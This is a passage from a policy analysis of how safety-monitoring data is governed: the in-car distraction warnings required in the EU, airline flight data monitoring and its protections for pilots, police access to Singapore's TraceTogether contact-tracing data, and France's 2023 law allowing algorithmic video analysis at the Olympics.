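American cars may soon have stricter monitoring too. A 2021 law requires new cars to detect impaired drivers and "prevent or limit" their driving. The road safety regulator missed its 2024 deadline for the detailed rules and now aims to finish them by 2027, Reason reported. In April 2026 the regulator judged that none of the technology was close to ready for sale. If a detector can stop a car from moving, a false alarm may leave someone stranded. The manufacturer would then have a strong reason to keep the data so it could show that the decision was correct.

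Countries that adopt only the UN regulation on distraction warnings may have to add two of the EU's data safeguards themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that a UN forum adopted the regulation in March 2026 and based it on the EU's technical rules. Those rules mention the closed loop, but the explicit ban on third-party access and the duty to delete data immediately are in Article 6(3).

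### What deletion costs

The closed loop makes it harder to find out whether the warnings prevent crashes. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told the German news agency that field studies show the systems can improve where drivers look, but that there is still no proof they lower crash risk in real traffic. Without stored data, a carmaker cannot easily count false alarms across its fleet or see how many drivers switch the system off. It also cannot offer the clip-based coaching that reduced risky driving in the NIOSH study, though most private motorists have no one to coach them.

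Crash recorders could fill part of the gap. The 2019 regulation also requires an event data recorder, which drivers cannot turn off and which stores speed, braking and the state of the safety systems shortly before, during and just after a collision. The recorder must not store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis, including vehicle approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* lists a 2026 proposal to add two values: whether the distraction warning was on, and how many seconds had passed since the last warning, up to 240. Storing these values would keep a little information after it has been processed, which is in some tension with Article 6(3), but it would be far less intrusive than keeping video.

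Even then, crash data alone could be misleading. Suppose the warning was off in 30% of crashed cars. If drivers turn it off for 10% of their driving, the system may be preventing crashes, or careless drivers may be more likely to disable it. If they turn it off for 30%, the figure suggests no benefit. Researchers would need to know how people use the system on ordinary trips, perhaps from volunteers who agree to share their data, or from anonymous totals that each car keeps without images. A trial that gave some volunteers working warnings and others silent ones would be better, since it would separate the effect of the warning from the habits of the people who leave it on.

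Individuals lose evidence too. After a fatal crash, neither a driver accused of looking at a phone nor the victim's family can use the gaze data to show whether the accusation is true.

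## Flight data monitoring in airlines

Airlines keep their flight data for months or years, whereas European law protects drivers by making the car delete its data immediately. An airliner records its speed, height, engine settings and control movements on every flight, and analysts search the recordings for signs of trouble before anyone gets hurt. A chief pilot could use the same recordings to find out who lands hard or flies too fast, so pilots accepted the monitoring only with strict limits on who may identify who flew a particular flight.

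Europeans usually call the practice flight data monitoring, and Americans call it flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). European law requires it for commercial airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes, while for American airlines it is voluntary. Most of the analysis doesn't need machine learning.

### Finding an unstable approach

The data usually come from a quick access recorder, a separate device from the crash-protected "black box". AVweb's *FOQA*, a lawyer's article from the late 1990s, put the recorder's price at under $20,000 and said it often collected more than four times as much data as the black box. Staff retrieve the data on a memory card, or the aircraft transmits them after landing.

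Software then compares each flight with limits that the airline has set. One common target is the unstable approach, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or descending too steeply. Suppose an airliner approaches at 140 knots on the usual slope of 3 degrees. One knot is about 101 feet per minute, so:

Normal rate of descent = 140 × 101 × tan(3°) ≈ 740 feet per minute

An airline might set a descent rate limit of 1,000 feet per minute for any aircraft less than 1,000 feet above the ground. If a flight descends at 1,250 feet per minute for six seconds at a height of 800 feet, the software logs an event. The descent rate has to stay above the limit for a minimum time, because otherwise a gust or a faulty reading could trigger an event.

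Analysts also look for patterns across many flights. Suppose 2% of an airline's approaches are unstable, but at one airport 60 out of 1,200 are, or 5%. At the usual rate there would be about 24, and that number would typically vary by only about 5 by chance. Something about the airport is probably causing the problem, such as a badly designed approach or controllers who keep aircraft high for too long. The airline can find this out without knowing who flew those approaches.

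Researchers have also tried using machine learning to find flights that look unusual in the data but break no written limit. This might reveal hazards nobody thought to look for, but it would also make it harder for pilots to agree in advance on what the software may flag, because no one would have written the rule down.

### From the software to a phone call

If one of those 60 flights needs explaining, somebody has to talk to the crew. Only the *gatekeeper* may identify which crew was involved. The gatekeeper is someone both the airline and its pilots trust, usually a pilot from the union.

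An analyst first checks that the event is real. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, by ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, gives the example of flights that descend unusually fast into one airport. In many cases air traffic control has told the pilots to do this, but the recorder doesn't capture the instruction, so the descent looks like poor flying. The airline may therefore ask the gatekeeper to find out more.

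The international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA) publishes a model contract, the *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023). Under it, three people decide whether to contact the crew about an event: the programme manager, a representative of the pilot's fleet and a representative of the pilots' association. If they decide to, the gatekeeper calls the crew and asks how and why the event happened. The pilots can refuse to talk. If they talk, the gatekeeper writes a report without their names and sends it to the pilots and to a joint committee.

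The committee includes safety, training and flight operations staff, a data analyst and the pilots' representatives. It may decide to change a manual, ask for a different approach procedure or offer the pilot extra training. It also tracks the number of calls, because too many would make each one less valuable. The system closes most events automatically before they reach the committee.

The main terms of the template are fairly short:

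| Subject | Wording | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Linking data to a crew | The pilots' representative is "the only one who can link FDAP data to an individual flight or crew" | Colleagues at a small airline may guess who was flying |
| Personnel files | "No record shall be kept on an individual pilot's file" | The committee keeps records without names in its own database |
| Declining an interview | "no punitive action shall be taken against a crew member" for declining | The committee can still ask for training |
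| Extra training | It "shall not be used as a disciplinary action" | No clause covers a pilot who refuses it |
| Identifying the crew | The committee must decide on this "unanimously" | The pilots' association "will normally agree" if safety requires it |
| Misuse of data | "either party can revoke the Agreement" | A European airline must still monitor its flights |

The unanimity rule gives the pilots' representative a veto, which is much more power than San Diego's privacy board or Amazon's drivers had. The template also bars the airline from appointing a manager who supervises pilots as the representative, even at a small company where one person may hold several posts.

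### How anonymous is the data?

Removing names does not fully conceal a crew's identity, because the date and flight number are enough to find them in the roster. Blurring faces in a warehouse has the same weakness. Maintenance staff, some of whom work for outside contractors, may also handle the recordings before identifying details are removed. *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015), an industry guide from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, therefore tells airlines to plan for this stage too. It suggests removing identifying details after six months and keeping the rest for five years.

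The guide also describes software that gives each pilot a permanent code number. An analyst can then see that pilot 4172, say, has had five unstable approaches this year, without knowing who that is. If the pattern suggests poor flying, the airline may identify the pilot and arrange training. This helps safety, because pilots may not notice their own bad habits, but it also means the system follows individuals, and their protection depends on who holds the list of codes.

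Under European rules, airlines can also lift confidentiality for "gross negligence or significant continuing safety concern", but they must define when they may do so. According to the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, discipline may be justified in very rare cases of recklessness. If extra training doesn't work, the records should go to the manager in charge of crew training. Non-punitive treatment is therefore a strong default, but the exceptions depend on how each airline and its pilots define gross negligence.

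### Why the regulator gave up its evidence

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, normally punishes pilots and airlines that break its rules. It had to give up some of its power to punish them before flight data monitoring programmes could start there.

At a safety conference in January 1995, officials and airlines discussed a projection that accidents would become more frequent as traffic grew, even if the accident rate stayed the same. FAA's *Policy on the Use for Enforcement Purposes of Information Obtained* (1998) recounts the participants' view that enforcement alone was unlikely to lower the accident rate further. Airlines would have to find hazards themselves, and foreign carriers had long used flight data to do so.

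Pilots could refuse to cooperate, and they had reason to be wary of an informal promise. The FAA's enforcement handbook said the agency would use black box data only to support other evidence, but according to AVweb, published decisions showed it using such data to try to suspend pilots' licences.

In February 1995 the head of the FAA wrote to the pilots' union and the airlines' association, promising to limit enforcement during a trial. The 1998 policy extended that promise to all approved programmes, except in egregious cases. Congress then told the agency to put the protection into a regulation. In July 2000 the FAA proposed one that banned punitive enforcement but allowed "remedial" enforcement based on the data. Airlines and pilots' groups objected that this "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness of any FOQA program". They had already said they would leave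 the programmes unless there was a binding rule.

The FAA gave way in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which contains the final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, effective 30 November 2001. Under the rule, the agency may not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, supply summary statistics and report what it does to correct problems.

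Twelve American operators had such programmes at the time, nearly all of them major airlines. The FAA had identified 30 candidates and expected the whole industry to take part within 20 years.

Under the rule, the FAA can withdraw its approval of an airline's programme if the two disagree about how to fix a hazard, but only data collected after the withdrawal lose their protection. This safeguard prevents an official from cancelling the programme to get at earlier recordings.

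However, the rule protects only the data. If the summary statistics show many unstable approaches at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and punish violations they see, and the agency said it fully expected to do so. That seems a reasonable compromise, since an inspector has to witness a new violation, but it is weaker than the arbitrator's ban at PG&E, which also covered misconduct found through the data.

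The rule also binds only the FAA. An airline can still discipline its own pilots unless a contract or company policy prevents it. The lawyer writing for AVweb worried that pilots without a union would depend on their employer's goodwill. The lawyer also feared that a ban on using the data would prevent pilots from clearing themselves of a false accusation, but this may not have happened, since the final wording restricts only the FAA's use.

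### Limits on disclosure

Airlines also worried that anything they gave the government could end up in a newspaper, because American freedom of information law lets the public request government records. A 1996 law, 49 U.S.C. 40123, allows the FAA to withhold safety information that people provide voluntarily, if disclosure would discourage them from providing it.

The agency applied this law to flight data in 2003 because U.S. airlines had not let even summary statistics leave their premises, according to the current version of the order, FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022). FAA staff could view the statistics on site, but the agency could not compile national statistics from them.

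The order covers the data, the identities of pilots and airlines, and the corrective measures. Another government agency can receive the information only after promising in writing to follow the same rules. The FAA can still publish summaries without names, for example to explain a new regulation, and can release data to support a case about criminal or deliberate acts. The agency conceded that airlines remained "highly reluctant" to share, partly because its staff might release the information by mistake.

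The FAA issued another such order in October 2026, protecting certain safety information shared by industry groups (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### What Europe changed in 2025

European pilots have less power to refuse monitoring, because it is compulsory for larger airliners. The law compensates by requiring the system to be "non-punitive" and to protect the source of the data, whether or not the pilots have a union. Under supporting rules, the airline and crew representatives should sign a procedure that protects pilots' identities.

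The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published amendments to those supporting rules on 5 December 2025, according to its *Part-ORO*. They apply two years later, partly because some airlines may have to renegotiate their agreements with pilots. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2025) explains the changes and the objections to them.

Several of the amendments concern privacy. An airline's internal compliance checks will have to cover the procedure that protects crew identity, which means testing whether the airline follows its own agreement. EASA also recommends that airlines protect crew identity whenever they use the data for something other than safety monitoring. This clause is the most relevant to function creep, but it is in the agency's guidance, which does not bind airlines, so a national regulator cannot fault an airline merely for ignoring it.

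During the consultation, one comment argued that secrecy is impossible at a small operator because everyone involved in operations inevitably has access to identified data. EASA replied that even there, only specifically authorised people should have access. EASA was also not persuaded by a proposal to let management approve the procedure alone if talks with the pilots failed. It answered that in more than ten years, airlines had reported very few difficulties in reaching agreement.

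Other amendments increase the amount of data. Airlines should keep at least 80% of their raw or decoded flight data from the past two years to see seasonal patterns and test new kinds of event. One respondent said two years was longer than necessary, while another wanted five. There is more reason to keep flight data for a long time than Amazon's scanner records, because a slow trend or a winter hazard doesn't show up in a month of data. But the longer an airline keeps flight data, the more it depends on the gatekeeper.

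### Has the purpose held for 25 years?

The formal limit has lasted well, whereas the stated purpose of San Diego's first streetlight cameras lasted about two years. The FAA's exception is still the one that Congress and the industry settled on, for "criminal or deliberate acts", and the agency repeated it in its 2022 order.

It is much harder to know what happens inside airlines. Signatories are supposed to audit their agreement, but the template doesn't require them to publish the results. A pilot who suspects that a manager has misused flight data would probably raise it privately through the union. EASA's remark about few difficulties refers to signing agreements, not to whether airlines keep to them. The small number of public scandals is therefore only modest evidence that airlines behave well.

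At least one airline has misused a cockpit voice recorder, which holds voice recordings rather than routine flight data. According to a paper for a 2008 meeting of ICAO, the UN aviation body, a check pilot ordered the recorder's removal, in violation of international rules, and the airline disciplined a captain in ways its own rules did not provide for. The international pilots' federation and others sent letters of protest. The episode shows that a manager with physical access to a recorder can ignore the rules governing its use.

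Secondary use has been clearer in American courts, though the cases so far concern the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a related scheme in which airline staff report their own mistakes to a committee of the airline, the union and the FAA. After a Comair aircraft crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, lawyers for the victims' relatives sought the airline's ASAP reports. Comair asked the court to read a legal privilege into section 40123, and the court refused, according to Nemsick (2008), in *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege*.

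A second case followed the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, which killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. Colgan relied on a 1997 decision that had given ASAP reports partial protection. In *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc* (2013), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York declined to follow that decision and ordered the airline to hand over its ASAP reports from 2005 onwards. The judge reasoned that Congress had created a privilege for cockpit voice recordings and could have done the same for ASAP reports if it had wanted to.

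The same reasoning would probably apply to flight data. AVweb had predicted that such data might be even more exposed to disclosure in court, because the courts that protected internal safety reviews often protected opinions but not facts. A family suing over a hard landing would want to know whether the airline had recorded dozens of earlier ones and done nothing.

There is a good argument for letting them find out, because if an airline ignored its own warnings, secrecy would protect the company more than its pilots. But pilots may then stop reporting, and nobody would get the warnings. The Lexington court considered this risk and thought that Congress and the FAA had already provided enough incentives to report. ASAP still existed in 2013, seven years after the Comair crash, but that doesn't show whether staff had become more careful about what they wrote.

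The FAA also still goes to court for records that name people. In 2026 a federal judge ordered Air Wisconsin to give the agency records of a hard landing at Chicago's O'Hare airport in March 2024, WHBY reported. The aircraft needed repairs, but nobody had told the FAA. The airline had argued that the agency could not force it to release records naming the people involved. The WHBY report doesn't mention flight monitoring data, so this may not be a breach of the 2001 bargain. The case suggests that pilots should not expect a voluntary programme to hide an event that the FAA can investigate by other means.

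### What the data have achieved

Airlines and regulators confidently describe the safety benefits but rarely quantify them. In the FAA's three-year trial, monitoring detected hard landings, unstable approaches, unexpected autopilot disconnections and ground proximity warnings. It also found rough runways and signs of structural fatigue. Data on unstable approaches at particular airports later led airlines and the FAA to change checklists, training and air traffic procedures.

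These are real improvements, but neither the 1998 policy nor the later order includes an estimate of how many accidents they prevented. Such an estimate would be difficult to make. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per 2 million flights would have an accident every four years on average, and an 8% chance of having none in ten years. If monitoring halved the risk, that chance would rise to 29%, so an accident-free decade would be only weak evidence that the programme worked.

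The rate of unstable approaches is a better measure, because an airline has many more of them. If the rate falls from 5% to 2% at one airport after a change in procedure, but stays at 5% at similar airports without the change, the change probably helped. Airlines already have the data to publish such comparisons without naming a pilot.

A programme with strong protections can still monitor safety poorly. Before the 2025 amendments, EASA found that the European rules set no minimum performance for collecting or analysing data and no minimum list of risks to cover. After a serious incident involving an Air France A340 in Bogotá in March 2017, French investigators asked EASA to ensure that airlines monitored take-off performance, including long take-offs. Under the amended rules, an airline should notice within 22 days or 10 flights if an aircraft has stopped supplying data, and should fix the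 fault within 120 days.

### Letting pilots see their own flights

Newer apps let pilots replay their own flights and look for things to improve. IFALPA (2025) addressed this second use of the same data in an addendum to its template instead of treating it as part of the original agreement.

Under the addendum, a flight appears in the app only if every pilot on board has consented. Pilots can withdraw without penalty, and the airline may never use the app for discipline or to identify a crew. The app also may not compare a pilot with the fleet average, which removes an easy way to rank pilots. The company behind the app may send the airline only combined data that do not identify anyone.

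The addendum is a good model for introducing a new use because both sides have to agree to it before any data are transferred. That is a stronger requirement than the notice UPS owes its drivers' union. But the addendum is only a template, and it has no force unless an airline signs it.

### Cameras in the cockpit

The same addendum bans cockpit sound and images from all routine monitoring. It allows them only in official accident investigations and for checking that the recorder works. Pilots have been much less willing to accept cameras than flight data, although investigators have long wanted cameras.

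The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has called for image recorders on airliners since 2000. The FAA did not require them for more than two decades. Pilots' unions opposed them, largely because they feared that others would leak the pictures or use them for purposes other than investigating accidents. That fear explains only part of the delay, because the cost of fitting recorders to existing aircraft was another obstacle.

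Investigators argue that the existing recorders leave gaps. Flight data can show that a switch moved, but often not which pilot moved it. The data may not show what a failing display was showing, whether there was smoke, or whether one pilot had collapsed. The voice recorder helps only if somebody speaks. When a crew has died, a few seconds of cockpit video could settle a question that would otherwise take years to answer, and could point to a fault in other aircraft of the same type.

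Pilots reply that video is more intrusive and easier to misread. A picture of someone looking out of the window proves little about their attention, but a jury or a television audience may find it damning. Families could also see a relative's last moments online. Cameras would film pilots on every flight to help investigate accidents that almost none of them will have.

American law protects cockpit voice recordings more strongly than flight data. FAA rules bar the use of voice recordings for enforcement, and lawyers in civil cases need a special court order to get them, as AVweb explains. Similar rules for images would restrict their use by the regulator and the courts. They would do less to stop a manager from having the recorder removed from the aircraft, as in the case presented to ICAO.

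Technical limits could reduce that risk further. The camera could face the instruments rather than the pilots, and the recorder could overwrite its images after a couple of hours. It could also encrypt them with a key that only accident investigators hold, so that an airline that removed the recorder could not watch them. Investigators would lose evidence about who did what if the camera saw only the instruments, but they would still learn more than if pilots kept cameras out of the cockpit altogether.

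## Singapore's TraceTogether and police access to contact tracing data

TraceTogether was Singapore's national system for finding people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. It ran on phones and small wearable tokens that logged each other over Bluetooth. Although it involved no machine learning, few safety systems have such a complete public record of a promise about data, how it was broken and the attempt to repair it. American airlines and pilots had pressed their regulator until it turned its promise into a binding rule, whereas people in Singapore had only the government's promise for the first ten months. A general police power turned out to override that promise.

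### How the Bluetooth exchange worked

The government launched the app on 20 March 2020. Smart Nation's *Launch of New App for Contact Tracing* (2020), the official factsheet, and *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) describe the basic process:

1. A user registers a mobile number, which the government stores with a user ID. From June 2020 the app also asked for a national identity number.
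2. The phone broadcasts temporary codes. Only the Ministry of Health holds the key that turns a code back into a user ID.
3. When two users come close, their phones swap codes and estimate the distance and duration. Each phone keeps an encrypted log, for 21 days at first and later for 25.
4. If a user tests positive, a contact tracer asks for the log, and the user agrees to upload it.
5. The ministry decrypts the codes, looks up the phone numbers and calls the contacts.

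The app did not collect GPS locations, and the government did not know whom anyone had met until the fourth step. But with the ministry's key and register, officials could read any log they obtained. *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19* (2020) adds that the government could in theory have tracked people by placing Bluetooth receivers in public places, though there was no reason to think it did.

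A separate check-in system called SafeEntry recorded which premises people visited, and the government stored those records on its own server.

TraceTogether could record an encounter only if both people carried a working device. If people mixed at random, the share of encounters it could record was the square of the share of people carrying one. In June 2020 about one person in three had the app, which gives about 11%. At 80% participation the figure rises to 64%, so the government had good reason to want nearly everyone to join.

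### An assurance that was already wrong

Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, told Parliament on 5 June 2020 that the data "is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). The app's privacy statement said the same. But section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether.

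The police had already used this power. On 10 May 2020 someone stabbed a jogger, and the police asked for TraceTogether data that month, according to the news site Mothership (2021). The data, reportedly from the victim's phone, did not help because the suspect had not installed the app. The Singapore Police Force's *Man Arrested For Murder At Punggol Field Road* (2020) credits the arrest to inquiries, CCTV and information from the public.

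The police could use TraceTogether data without any change to the system. A privacy notice can bind the body that runs a system, but it cannot override a statutory police power to demand the data. The same problem can arise with any safety system that keeps readable records. The closed loop in European cars is meant to avoid it by leaving no data to demand.

Balakrishnan said he learned of the error in late October 2020, after a member of the public asked about murder cases. He then discussed with Cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data, Mothership (2021) reported. In early December an MP, Christopher de Souza, filed a question about police access. On 4 January 2021 the junior home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, answered in Parliament that the police could obtain the data (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The privacy statement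 changed that afternoon, according to the opposition MP Gerald Giam (*TraceTogether and police investigations*, 2021).

During the delay, the government made 70% participation a condition for easing restrictions. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, the opposition leader Pritam Singh (2021) said participation rose from around 50% in early December to 70% on 21 December. Roughly a million people therefore joined after the minister knew the assurance was wrong. Singh said some Singaporeans suspected officials of holding back the news until participation reached the target. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since ministers were also debating an exemption.

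Balakrishnan told Parliament on 5 January, "I had not thought of the CPC", meaning the Criminal Procedure Code (Balakrishnan, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). In February he took "full responsibility for this mistake" (Sim, *Coronavirus*). He also said that adding "subject to prevailing legislation" to the original assurance would have avoided the dispute. That wording would have been accurate, but few users would have realised it meant police could use their data in murder investigations.

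### What the February 2021 law changed

Parliament passed an urgent amendment on 2 February. Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) restricts identifiable data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry to contact tracing and to cases involving seven categories of serious offence:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
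- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injuries
- drug offences punishable by death
- escape from custody, if the police reasonably believe the person will cause imminent harm
- kidnapping, abduction and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, "such as rape or sexual assault by penetration"

These limits apply "despite any other written law", so section 20 cannot override them. They also protect data collected before the amendment. Anyone who receives an order outside the list may refuse it, and only Parliament can add a category of offence. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The maximum fine was S$5,000 under the general public sector law that Tan had cited in January.

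The law does not require a judge to approve police requests for the data. Tan promised that only officers of at least inspector rank would make requests, and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve each one (Tan, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021). He also promised logs of who had accessed the data. None of these promises are in the bill's clauses, so the police could presumably relax the procedure without returning to Parliament.

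The categories are also less precise than they look. The opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021) pointed out in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that "such as" introduces examples, not a complete list. Tan replied that only rape and sexual assault by penetration would count, but the text doesn't clearly say so. He also conceded that if a court tried a serious and a lesser offence together, it would not be feasible to separate the data used for each.

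Lim also raised a problem for defendants. The law lets people use their own data, which might show that a suspect was elsewhere or with someone else. But devices delete their logs after 25 days, and defence lawyers often join a case weeks after the arrest.

### What the Apple-Google design withheld

In 2020 Apple and Google offered governments an alternative called Exposure Notification. Phones using it also swap changing codes, but nobody holds a central key that links the codes to people. If users test positive, they can publish the codes their phones have sent. Other phones download these codes, compare them with the ones they have received, and show a warning if any match.

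The police therefore have no central contact list or register to request. If they seized one phone, its log would contain only random-looking codes. They might find a match by seizing a second phone, but they would first need to know whose to seize.

Health authorities lose information for the same reason. *Two reasons why Singapore is sticking with TraceTogether's protocol* (2020), by Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), gives the example of three infected people who meet three others. Exposure Notification warns the second group, but contact tracers cannot tell which infected person exposed whom, so they cannot reconstruct the chain of transmission or find its source. Someone without symptoms may receive repeated warnings of exposure when they were the one infecting the others.

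The design also relies on people to report their infections and act on warnings, with no contact tracer to call them. It needs a smartphone, which about one in five Singaporeans lacked, while TraceTogether also worked with tokens. But the design worked properly on iPhones, where TraceTogether had to stay open on the screen to work best.

These losses are real, even though GovTech was defending its own product, but their size is less certain. The government said that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average contact tracing time from four days to under a day and a half (MDDI, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). That figure combines several tools, including SafeEntry, and does not compare TraceTogether with Exposure Notification.

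### The argument over police access

Mothership (2021) reported that Balakrishnan called it "unconscionable" to stop the police from acting when someone's life or safety was at stake. He asked MPs to imagine the parents of a kidnapped child finding the child's token and begging the police to unlock it. Tan added that after a terrorist attack, the logs might identify accomplices planning another. The government also argued that the police can obtain bank and phone records, which are also sensitive, under the same code.

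Singh doubted that the police needed the data. They already had cameras, witnesses, informants and forensic tools, and he did not think convenience justified risking the trust that contact tracing depended on. He would have preferred a complete ban on police access. His Workers' Party still voted for the bill because it gave the police much less power than section 20 had.

Giam worried that petty offenders, reluctant witnesses and people who distrusted the government would switch the app off. Even a fairly small number doing so could matter. If 80% of people carried a device but one in ten of them disabled it, participation would fall to 72%, and the share of encounters the system could record would fall from 64% to about 52%.

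The smaller Progress Singapore Party opposed the bill. Its representative Leong Mun Wai wanted the government to keep its original promise, even when a minister asked whether this would apply to a kidnapping with no other evidence. The minister replied, "We would not trade a child's life for something like that," according to *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* (Fan, 2021).

The kidnapping example is persuasive, but it supports a narrower power than the one Parliament approved. The parents want the police to read the token, so a rule requiring consent from the user or the user's family would have been enough. That rule would not have let police take data from a terrorist suspect's phone or from a witness who refused to help.

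Opposition MPs cited Australia, which had promised to deny police access to its contact tracing data. But Australian state police later obtained centralised check-in records several times, according to *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021). A ban on police access therefore has to cover every system that holds similar data, including check-in systems.

### Did people stop using it?

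Few people left the programme after the disclosure. In the following month, about 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined. By 30 April 2021 the programme had 4.9 million users, about 92% of the population over the age of six, and 1,155 people had asked to leave (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, 2021). About 5,900 people left between January 2021 and April 2022 (Teo, *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*, 2022).

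These figures are weak evidence of trust, because the government was making the app or token compulsory for entering shops, restaurants and workplaces. Leaving the programme would have made daily life difficult, but people could have switched off Bluetooth after checking in without that difficulty, and they would still have counted as users.

Huang, Tay and colleagues surveyed 4,097 people at a public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 for *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (2022). They used software to score the sentiment of the words people used to describe their concerns. The scores were lowest in January 2021, but uptake of TraceTogether kept rising. In mid-February, 93 of 99 older respondents and 100 of 116 younger ones said they used it. The researchers interviewed different people each month, so some of the change in sentiment may reflect who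 was at the hospital.

*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 626 TraceTogether users in early 2021 and again that August, asking whether they would use it if it were optional. Greater privacy concern predicted only slightly less willingness (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), while perceived benefits were a much stronger predictor (0.53). The first survey began in January 2021, so it provides no baseline from before the disclosure of police access. In later interviews with 12 people, one felt betrayed by the government, another said only criminals should worry, and a third said she could leave her token at home.

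The disclosure probably damaged trust, but its effect on how much people used TraceTogether is unknown. The health ministry could have compared the number of encounters per day in logs that infected users uploaded before and after 4 January. The law allowed such analysis of anonymised data, though there would have been few logs to compare in a period with few infections.

### Who could check?

In September 2021 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told Parliament that the police had not accessed any contact tracing data for investigations since February (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether the Singapore Police Force has*, 2021). In April 2022 he said that the request for TraceTogether data in the 2020 murder case was still the only one (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). Neither reply covers police use of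 SafeEntry before February 2021, which Giam had asked about.

The replies are probably accurate, since a false answer would have been very damaging after the first scandal. But they came from the minister responsible for the police. Prosecutors would have to reveal any contact tracing data they used in court, but a detective could use the data to find a suspect and then rely on other evidence. Police officers also worked as contact tracers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *1133 Days on Duty Part 2* (2023), so an audit log would have to show which officer opened a record and why.

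An official appointed under the Government Data Office was to investigate misuse. Singh had suggested a neutral commissioner or ombudsman to monitor the government's investigative powers, which would have provided a check from outside the ministries.

The law also let a minister decide when the programme would end. Giam called this provision a sunset clause, but it had no fixed expiry date, and he asked what would happen if COVID-19 never disappeared. Most compulsory check-ins ended in April 2022. Mothership (2023) reported that the health ministry had deleted its identifiable data by February 2023. The minister then set 5 January 2024 as the legal end date, and by 1 February the government had deleted the remaining data, including registration details it had kept in case the programme had to restart quickly (MDDI, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

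The police are keeping the data from the murder case indefinitely. They say they may have to disclose it if someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later. That is a reasonable protection for a defendant, but Balakrishnan told Parliament in 2021 that data used in investigations would be deleted once court proceedings ended.

The technology journalist Grace Chng (2024), in *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*, welcomed the deletion but asked how anyone could know it had happened. She called for an audit with published findings. Before the shutdown, an auditor could have inspected the servers and backups and checked the minister's replies against the promised access logs. But the government had already dismantled the systems behind TraceTogether and SafeEntry when it announced the deletion, so an auditor would have had to rely mainly on whatever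 records the government kept.

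## France's law on AI analysis of public video

French legislators allowed police and transport operators to run AI software on public cameras for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The law had a sunset clause, which ended this power on a set date unless legislators renewed it. Singapore's Parliament, by contrast, let a minister decide when TraceTogether would end. The French law also limited the software to detecting a closed list of events and required an evaluation before the power expired.

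Some French cities, including Nice and Marseille, had already launched projects using such software. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, concluded in 2022 that police needed a specific law to use the software on public streets. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 therefore legalised the practice but also restricted it. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation, describes the rules and the results.

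### What the law allowed

The software could analyse images only in real time, and only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. That included concerts, football matches and Christmas markets as well as the Olympics. The cameras had to be at or near the venue, or on the public transport and roads serving it. A decree of August 2023 listed the eight things the software could detect:

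- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people in one place
- fires starting

The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data, and it barred operators from linking the software to other personal data systems. Operators could use the software to detect an abandoned suitcase, for example, but not to look for its owner.

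A person had to check every alert. Staff saw only the camera, the time and the type of event, with nothing marked on the image, so they had to find the cause themselves. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual. Despite these limits, France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, called the experiment a new stage in the surveillance of public space in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), and warned that staff might end up following the software instead of checking it.

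The interior ministry bought the software and supervised its set-up. For each event, the prefect, who represents the national government locally, decided whether the use was proportionate and could authorise it for up to a month. The CNIL gave an opinion on the decree, then received each authorisation and a written commitment from the operator to follow the rules. Parliament set the limits but left approval of each use to the prefect, whereas San Diego's elected council voted on each technology.

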